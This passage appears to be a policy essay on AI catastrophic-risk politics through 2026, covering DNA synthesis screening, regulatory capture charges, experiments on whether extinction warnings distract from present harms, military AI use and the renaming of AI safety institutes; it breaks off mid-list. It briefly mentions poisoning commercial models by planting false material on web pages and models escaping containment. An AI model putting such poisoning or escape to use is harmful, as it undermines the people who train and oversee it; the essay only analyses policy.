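On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer and dozens of scientists and security experts, called on Congress to act against biological weapons. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls for a law on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online. Sellers would have to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records. Makers of machines that print DNA would have similar duties. The measure does not regulate AI. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a similar bill in February, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

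The AI companies would pay nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of how worried they are. The cost, which may be modest, would fall on DNA sellers and, through higher prices, on laboratories. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) notes that free screening software exists and that many sellers already screen, although experts estimate that a fifth of orders still go unchecked. The expensive part is paying skilled people to review flagged orders. The paper cites a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, a figure that depends heavily on how much screening is assumed to reduce the risk.

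Some of the signatories stand to gain. Several executives of Twist Bioscience signed, and Twist is one of about four companies that control much of the bulk market. The head of Aclid, which sells screening services, also signed. Hovde and colleagues, who favour the law, think regulatory capture is unlikely because economies of scale in manufacturing hold newcomers back far more than the cost of screening does. They also expect the law to help American firms against cheaper Chinese suppliers that may not screen. That is a kind of protection, but it is hard to separate from the law's purpose, since an attacker would look for a seller who doesn't screen.

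The letter did not ask Congress to relieve AI companies of any duties, though a suspicious reader might see them shifting responsibility onto another industry. One expert told Wei and colleagues about a similar tactic, in which developers of general-purpose models try to move legal duties onto the businesses that use them. But the letter's signatories were not all allies of the labs. They included Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Nancy Connell, the microbiologist who had complained about pressure from Open Philanthropy's money.

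The signatories were also more careful than Amodei had been before the Senate in 2023. They called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. DNA screening would address the physical part of an attack, which the laboratory trials suggest is still difficult, and it would do so whichever AI model an attacker had used.

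### The same charge as an argument for fewer rules

Investors and a Meta scientist, as well as ethics scholars, accused the labs of seeking regulatory capture in 2023. That June the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs many AI start-ups, argued in an essay that some chief executives wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in start-ups, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Yann LeCun of Meta, which was giving its models away, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

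Andreessen used an old theory about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because a ban removed their legal competitors. The Baptists' sincere support made bans that profited the bootleggers look respectable. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has likewise compared AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

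The bootleggers and Baptists theory is useful because it does not require anyone to be lying about the danger. But it applies only if bootleggers, the groups that stand to profit, support the law, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed or criticised SB 1047. The theory also cannot show that a law is bad, because bootleggers may profit from a good one.

Wei and colleagues questioned whether some of these accusations, including LeCun's and Andreessen's, were sincere, because they seemed to serve the accusers' own interests. One of their experts said that Andreessen's firm had announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. The expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

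In April 2024 ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, cited the RAND and OpenAI trials in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* to argue that experts had changed their minds and that early regulation would have stifled innovation without any benefit. ITIF was right about the chatbots of 2023, but it treated the trial results as a rebuttal to Amodei, whose forecast was about models two or three years away. Its recommendation was better. It called for stronger biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, as DNA screening does.

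White House adviser David Sacks repeated the charge on 14 October 2025, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, who had opposed licensing two years earlier. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country.

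Amodei replied a week later with a statement about "inaccurate claims", stressing that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful uses and minimise harmful ones. He also argued that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. The revenue argument is strong, since hardly any start-up earns that much. The customer argument is weaker, because regulatory capture would be aimed at start-ups that train competing models rather than those that buy access to Claude. Sacks also complained, more reasonably, that companies might have to follow different laws in different states, a concern that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

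The ethics scholars and the deregulators both distrusted the labs, but only the scholars wanted stricter rules. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the newsletter of Ng's company, argued in May 2026 that the free market should develop safety tests and that mandatory government tests might help leading developers thwart open-source competitors. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposed any government vetting of models, partly because of the risk of regulatory capture. If governments had followed this advice, the leading labs would have escaped regulation too.

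Critics on the left still make the older version of the charge. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejected Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. The next month, these critics could cite a draft law to support their charge.

### The companies' own proposals

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal legislation eight days apart. OpenAI's plan would have an evaluator examine new models but not let it block them. Anthropic's would let the government stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the two plans as sharply different. OpenAI was now proposing weaker regulation than the licences it had asked for in 2023, while Anthropic had come to favour stronger government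 control.

In October Politico published a leaked draft that turned Anthropic's plan into a bill, and the bill was considerably weaker. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to the report quoted in Merchant (2026), *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Officials would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to them or to the outside evaluators, who would certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, although he preferred the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

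Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also had reason to fear officials with wide powers, because it had temporarily lost the right to offer its best models to the public that summer. But a company that wants protection from arbitrary decisions can ask for clear standards, and Hashim points out that the draft never lets the Commerce Department set any.

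The draft is the clearest sign of capture in the record. It was a leading lab's attempt to weaken the rules, the kind of capture most of the experts had predicted. It would also have overridden the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had backed a year earlier while Sacks was blaming the company for the states' enthusiasm for regulation. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the provision on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

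## Did talk of weapons crowd out bias, labour and surveillance?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all dealt with catastrophes, and none would have helped a warehouse worker whose pace is set by a computer. The ethics scholars had feared in 2023 that catastrophic risks would draw attention away from present harms in this way.

Attention can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The public may have worried less about present harms after hearing about catastrophe. An experiment can test this by showing the warnings to some people and not to others.
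- Journalists may have written less about present harms, and foundations may have given less money to the groups that fight them. Testing this takes counts from before and after the spring of 2023.
- Lawmakers may have spent their time on catastrophe. The evidence is what they put on their agendas and what they passed, set against what they had done about the same harms earlier.

The critics claim that present harms would have got more attention without the warnings. Showing that those harms got too little attention is not enough to prove this, because they also got too little before anyone warned the Senate about bioweapons.

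### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

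Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article. One group saw only headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only headlines about its present harms, and the third only headlines about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

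Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distract people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

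| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | P-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
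| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance.

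Only one of the seven estimates supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level after correction. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. By a calculation from its p-value, the third result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. But the third experiment was not an exact repeat, because it included no British participants, who had made up half of the second.

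The positive estimates are not much firmer, since only one remained statistically significant after the correction. The results fit "no consistent effect" better than the idea that fear of extinction also makes people more worried about bias.

In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the two about equal in impact. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a review of messages about AI risk, concluded that campaigns based on the threat of extinction had not mobilised the public for long.

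Hoes worded the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured opinion right after a few minutes' reading, whereas the public in 2023 had months of coverage. The experiments also tested doomsday stories, which Hoes and Gilardi describe mainly as stories about AI escaping human control. A story about a terrorist with a chatbot might affect readers differently, since they already know what terrorism is.

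A bigger difficulty is that people rating risks don't have to choose between them. Someone can give extinction, bias and job losses nine out of ten each, but a Senate committee with one free morning has to pick which to discuss. A survey of the public therefore can't refute Richards and colleagues' argument about limited time.

### Press coverage

News coverage is more limited than concern because an editor has only so many reporters. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the harms in each article. They found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned at least one harm. An article could count in several categories.

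| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasion of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, harassment, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
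| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Discrimination appeared in 13.0 per cent of the articles and privacy in 13.6 per cent, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. The content-safety category, which covers chatbots that explain how to build chemical or biological weapons along with other harms, got less coverage than discrimination. These figures are evidence against the claim that existential risk and bioweapons dominated the news.

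The count has gaps, though. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, and the newspapers that senators read often have paywalls. They also dropped six categories that GPT-4o sorted badly, so the figures may miss much of the coverage of hacking. The shares are totals for almost three years, so they can't show whether coverage of bias dropped after spring 2023.

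*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share of language related to danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, and unexplained references to "AI risks" became more common. This gives some support to the complaint that coverage became vaguer and more alarmed. But the increase is small in absolute terms, and more talk of danger does not necessarily mean less talk of discrimination.

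Product news probably crowded out present harms more than talk of weapons did. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study of British coverage from 2018, five years before Altman and Amodei testified. Nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI centred on the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and people from industry made up a third of the sources, almost twice the share from universities.

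American outlets also emphasised different risks depending on their politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that misuse by malicious actors was the leading category of risk in right-leaning outlets, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. Misuse here includes fraud and disinformation as well as weapons. Republican and Democratic senators who followed AI in the news may therefore have formed quite different ideas of the problem.

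Google searches and social media are rougher measures of attention, but they show no obvious loss either. People searched for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" more after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Whittaker and Bender also gained Twitter followers faster. But interest in all AI topics was growing, and interest in bias might have grown more if extinction had not been in the news. Some of the new followers may also have been interested in the quarrel itself.

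### Grants

If the warnings diverted money, the likely losers were organisations such as DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main ones in the field, made grants to such groups before and during the debate.

| Recipient | Funder | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
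| DAIR | Ford | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

Each grant grew in dollars per year, and Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement and Amodei's testimony. DAIR's position is less clear than it looks in the table, because MacArthur had also given it $1 million over two years in 2021 and had apparently not renewed that grant by late 2023. Foundations plan months ahead, so 2023 is too early to see a slow change of priorities.

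Later funding commitments don't suggest that talk of weapons crowded out work on bias, labour and surveillance. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, with an emphasis on present harms. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That money also covers education and the arts, and some of it might have gone to the same causes without these commitments.

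The groups that work on catastrophe could still be much richer, since Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND alone are far larger than the grants in the table. But Moskovitz had funded work on catastrophic risks for years, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have given the money to the Algorithmic Justice League. The money gave the catastrophe groups more staff in Washington without taking staff from the groups that work on bias, labour and surveillance.

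### Lawmakers' time

The charge of distraction is most plausible in Congress, because its time is limited. A Senate committee hearing on 8 March 2023 covered both kinds of danger. Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, drew on a decade of research into how automated systems affect people, and Matheny of RAND spoke about threats to national security. By October, Venkatasubramanian feared that legislation would lack this balance, because Congress would probably act on AI only once.

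His fear makes sense if Congress is so slow that its first AI law will also be its last for many years, and if the people who worry about catastrophe have enough influence to decide what goes into it. A law on bioweapons would then do more than delay a law on biased hiring software, because members would consider AI dealt with and move on.

Remarks by Representative Ted Lieu give some support to the second condition. In November 2023 an advocate from the Future of Life Institute approached him at a film screening on Capitol Hill and urged him to restrict open-source models. Lieu told Politico afterwards that "very few" people asked him for rules on face recognition because of its bias (*DC vs. Silicon Valley*). He thought the groups that talked about existential threats should talk about such problems too.

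This is good first-hand evidence of who was lobbying one well-informed congressman, but weaker evidence of what the lobbying achieved, since Lieu made no promise to the advocate and went on to question her side's priorities. Other members objected in public. Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House science subcommittee, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". The concrete concerns she wanted prioritised included bias and privacy, but also cybersecurity, so on hacking she partly agreed with the people giving the warnings. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, and it put cyberattacks and terrorist content among the near-term risks.

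Senators' schedules were more balanced than Lieu's experience suggests. Schumer held nine private forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. One was about doomsday scenarios and another about national security, while five dealt with work, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright and transparency. At the doomsday forum, Haven told senators that such scenarios "should not distract Congress" from harms that Americans were already suffering. In their podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (2023), Bender and Hanna criticised the year's hearings as a whole for fixating on "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, while laws on data privacy were overdue.

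"Overdue" is accurate, but it weakens their argument, because Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law or restrict face recognition for years before anyone asked a senator how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Ordinary lobbying is a simpler explanation for the delay. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, as Lazzaro noted, and ChatGPT didn't come out until late that year.

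### What governments did

Biden's executive order was the first large test of how the American government would divide its attention. It told the Labor Department to publish principles for employers who use AI, the Justice Department to report on AI in sentencing and police surveillance, and the housing department to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had warned the same month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention.

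Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents compel firms to act for national defence, to make the largest AI companies report to the government. The sections on workers and civil rights mostly asked agencies for guidance and reports. A critic could fairly conclude that the order reserved binding rules for security. But Biden had no equivalent law for workplace software, so the difference may reflect his legal powers more than his priorities.

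The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of crowding out. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances in AI and loss of control, and only the fourth covered effects on society, including elections, civil rights and fairness. The British hosts had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down such harms, and that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to them. This argument has some merit, because a pathogen crosses borders in a way that a biased tenant-screening program does not. Vice President Kamala Harris still criticised the focus on existential risk in a speech during the summit. The agenda later changed, and the Paris summit of February 2025 gave far more room to jobs, the environment and public-interest uses of AI, which annoyed many safety researchers.

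By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, so catastrophe had not used up the one chance to legislate that Venkatasubramanian worried about. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It requires websites to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. Bender and Hanna had opened their article with present harms that included deepfake pornography.

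States did more. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, but postponed it the next year after businesses complained. Illinois barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. In 2025, California's legislature passed both SB 53 and a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed the labour bill. This comes closest to a case of catastrophic risks crowding out labour, but the legislature had found time for both bills, and Newsom's stated objection was that the labour bill's requirements on businesses were too broad.

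The EU's AI Act grew in a similar way. Its first draft, in 2021, focused on uses such as hiring, policing and credit. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models and kept the rules on those uses. Since February 2025 the law has banned scraping photographs to build face-recognition databases and, with some exceptions, software that reads workers' emotions.

Surveillance has fared worst in the United States, which still has no general federal law on face recognition. Nobody has shown that warnings about weapons are to blame. Harm is more likely to come from a bargain in which Congress passes one modest statute on frontier models and overrides state AI laws in exchange. Protections against bias could then disappear in the name of preventing catastrophe, much as Venkatasubramanian feared. Such efforts had repeatedly failed by April 2026, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't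 get about Washington* (2026).

### Can the two concerns help each other?

In 2023 Arvind Narayanan wrote with Lazar and Howard that more urgent risks than extinction should come first. When the Zurich experiments appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments tested, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the feared distraction had occurred in neither. From Biden's order onwards, he said, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

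Haven had given senators a practical reason to expect this. The tests and disclosure she wanted, and the option of not using a system at all, would help against biased benefits software now and leave the government better prepared for dangers it could not yet identify. Like Amodei's case for tests as practice, her argument depends on institutions that can serve more than one purpose. A government laboratory that has learned to test a model for knowledge of viruses has some of the staff and legal powers it would need to test for discrimination.

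However, some of the tools for preventing AI-made weapons don't help with bias or labour problems. A rule that applies only above 10²⁶ computing operations will miss almost every program that ranks job applicants, and screening DNA orders does nothing for data workers. An opinion article in The Hill blamed the split between the two camps for inaction in Congress, which it said had been "presented with a false choice". If so, the argument over whether weapons were a distraction may have done more damage than any distraction itself, though the article's evidence is weak.

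### Military surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) made a more specific version of the charge in *Mind the Gap*. They argued that the focus on CBRN weapons had hidden how armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which covers finding out where people are and deciding whom to attack.

According to this argument, fear of CBRN weapons led governments to focus their rules on how much computing power was used to train a model and whether its developer released the weights. Neither measure catches military use. Almost no model at the time exceeded the computing threshold in Biden's order, and an army can get what it needs from a smaller model adapted to one task.

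Khlaaf and colleagues also wrote about the personal data in commercial models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and images about ordinary people. There is no reliable way to remove that information or stop others from extracting it. The information advertisers use to sell things can also help an army build a list of targets. Governments worried about dangerous biology in the training data, but not about names, faces and habits. As evidence that this matters, Khlaaf and colleagues cited Gaza, where Israel had used systems called Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy in operations that killed many civilians. The systems relied on personal data and made errors.

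Commercial models also give an enemy new ways to attack, such as planting false material on web pages that developers will later use for training, or tampering with the work of the people who label data. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that it might be necessary to keep military systems and personal data apart from commercial models altogether.

They made a persuasive case that the rules had a gap. Their evidence that the focus on CBRN weapons caused it is much thinner, because they did not measure how much attention either subject got or compare it with an earlier period. They acknowledged that the Israeli systems were not general-purpose models, so even a perfect law on such models would not have covered them. Governments also routinely exempted their own armed forces long before 2023. The European Commission's draft AI Act left out military systems in April 2021, when hardly anyone in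 politics was discussing chatbots and pathogens.

The subject had not disappeared from Washington either. In April 2023, Lieu and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, and the Future of Life Institute made its film about the same danger. Biden's order left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which the White House published in October 2024, the month *Mind the Gap* appeared. But the bill and the film dealt with nuclear launch, which is very different from the routine use of other people's data to help choose targets.

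Later events have supported the prediction about use. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaches international norms. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Three of these companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023, which did not restrict sales to the military.

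The laws on frontier models left out military use. California's SB 53 covers help with CBRN weapons but excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company can therefore comply fully while its model helps the military pick targets. This is the best evidence for Khlaaf and colleagues' argument, although a state could hardly have regulated how the Pentagon fights, however much attention its legislators paid to bioweapons.

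By 2026 it was harder to call the subject hidden. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude, which was already running on classified military networks. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The company best known for warning about bioweapons had put surveillance at the centre of a national argument. But its surveillance restriction protected Americans, not the foreign civilians Khlaaf and colleagues were most worried about, and it was a contract term that another supplier could choose not to ask for.

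## Allies lost and allies gained

Warnings about pathogens and hackers may have lost safety advocates the support of unions and civil-rights groups and won them the support of security officials. Both claims require evidence that the warnings were the reason unions kept their distance or security officials took an interest, not just evidence that these things happened.

### Who kept their distance

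Senator Cory Booker, who had asked Altman about the concentration of power, told Politico in September 2023 that he was concerned about "existential things" but more struck by the AI that already sorted job applications and chose the advertisements on his phone (*DC vs. Silicon Valley*). He wanted to avoid unnecessary limits on research, and he remarked that the technology industry does not often select for "diversity of America". Bordelon noted that Booker, Kamala Harris and Valerie Foushee, who all resisted the focus on doomsday, are Black, unlike most of the lawmakers who sympathised with effective altruists. This did not surprise Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race at the University of California, Los Angeles, because she thought most of AI's near-term harms fell on Black communities.

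Booker's example of a distant danger was a "Terminator nightmare", in which a machine turns on people. He did not mention terrorists or pathogens. His remark is good evidence that doomsday talk did not win over an influential Democrat, but poor evidence of what he thought about warnings of AI-made weapons.

Roel Dobbe, who researches the safety of engineered systems at Delft University of Technology, should have been a natural ally. He told Bordelon that he no longer describes his work as "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now", and that he prefers "systems safety". He first met effective altruists about ten years earlier, as a student at Berkeley, and thought they were naive but harmless. He attributed the change to the money that technology billionaires put into the movement. His example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which began with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy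 in 2016, seven years before Amodei told the Senate about biology, and later received another $11 million.

The best evidence of lost labour support comes from Britain. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated it, and several union federations signed. The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" because the organisers had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples included people an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan.

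The signatories objected to speculation about remote "existential risks" and to a guest list that favoured large companies. Misuse had its own round table at Bletchley, so in practice their complaint covered weapons too. But they would have had almost as much to complain about if Sunak had removed only weapons from the agenda. The same is true of Booker and Dobbe.

### An older quarrel

Effective altruism was already drawing criticism before the 2023 warnings, which also counts against weapons as the main cause. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) described the movement as a conservative project that puts decisions in the hands of "a small set of technocrats". It opened with Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon backed by a political committee with $11 million from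 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. One constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds". In November 2022, Timnit Gebru criticised the movement's influence on AI research in Wired.

The split became public in March 2023, when Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected the pause letter, which did not warn about AI-made weapons. By the time Altman mentioned "novel biological agents" to the Senate in May, the two camps were already hostile to each other over money, ideology and extinction.

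Weapons talk could still have made things worse. Raji, for example, was angry about a specific study of bioweapons. Such talk clearly did harm relations with biosecurity researchers, several of whom resented what they saw as outsiders with grants taking over their subject. One of them, Nancy Connell, called the effective altruists a "cult". These researchers knew the field and objected to the weapons claims themselves. Safety advocates needed their support more than most people's, because it is hard to rebut a microbiologist who doubts a warning about microbes. Even this damage was not permanent, because Connell signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening along with the heads of the AI companies.

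Effective altruists also had trouble persuading people who did not oppose them. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Bordelon he had heard that they were struggling in Washington because they asked for "huge things" instead of modest, concrete ones. An anonymous researcher similarly said that frightening talk impresses a policymaker for two meetings, but the effect fades if the visitor never proposes anything to do. The weapons warnings may have had an advantage here, because a senator can order a test for dangerous biology or a check on DNA sales, while it is much less clear what to order to prevent the end of the world.

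### Senators

The usual example of an ally gained is Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah. In September 2023 he attended a hearing on AI-enabled threats at which researchers from RAND and CSET testified. Romney said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful about it, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, said she too was focused on the downsides.

Romney's remark at the hearing shows little about what caused it, since he may already have been terrified when he arrived. His later actions are better evidence. In April 2024 he and three other senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models. The proposal covered only extreme risks, which they listed as biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In December he, Hassan and three colleagues turned the idea into a bill, which Congress never passed, and he retired from the Senate in January 2025. Romney therefore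 made a legislative proposal in response to the weapons warnings, which he had not done in response to the extinction statement.

Fear of weapons did not always lead to support for rules. Mike Rounds, one of Schumer's partners on AI, told reporters in December 2023 that AI-assisted biological war was what "keeps me up at night", but he was unwilling to slow American companies much while Chinese ones raced ahead. Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies also paid the salaries of two AI staff members in his office, so his worry is hard to separate from that funding.

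### New names for the safety institutes

What governments kept when they reorganised their AI institutes is better evidence than what senators said. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both dropped "safety" from the names in 2025.

Britain moved first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry.

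On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick promised both to uphold national-security standards and to free innovators from them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was more pleased. Its response, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

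By November 2026 the centre had been renamed. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" as examples of the "demonstrable risks" that its staff test for. They coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and their duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The page's list of duties does not mention discrimination.

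The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits the same pattern. Trump's officials proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. They also wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. They told the government's standards agency, NIST, to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk in the same plan.

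Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and many of his advisers thought AI safety was a pretext for regulation, yet testing of models for weapons abilities continued. This is the strongest evidence that warnings about weapons won support that other arguments could not. It is also fairly good evidence that the support did not depend on proof. When Kyle renamed the British institute, researchers had not yet published the virology test on which AI beat most experts, and the laboratory trial that found no clear benefit to novices was still months away.

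Party politics explains part of the American pattern, because Trump's officials would have cut work on diversity even if no one had warned about pathogens. It does not explain why Britain's Labour government, which has close ties to the unions, chose to focus on security rather than bias.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 was the largest gain in security support. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that Trump had backed away from an earlier draft shortly before, and that the release of Mythos had partly inspired that draft. The government had already signed new testing agreements with companies in May, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach.

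The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a review that companies can choose to join. It works as follows:

1. Security agencies design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
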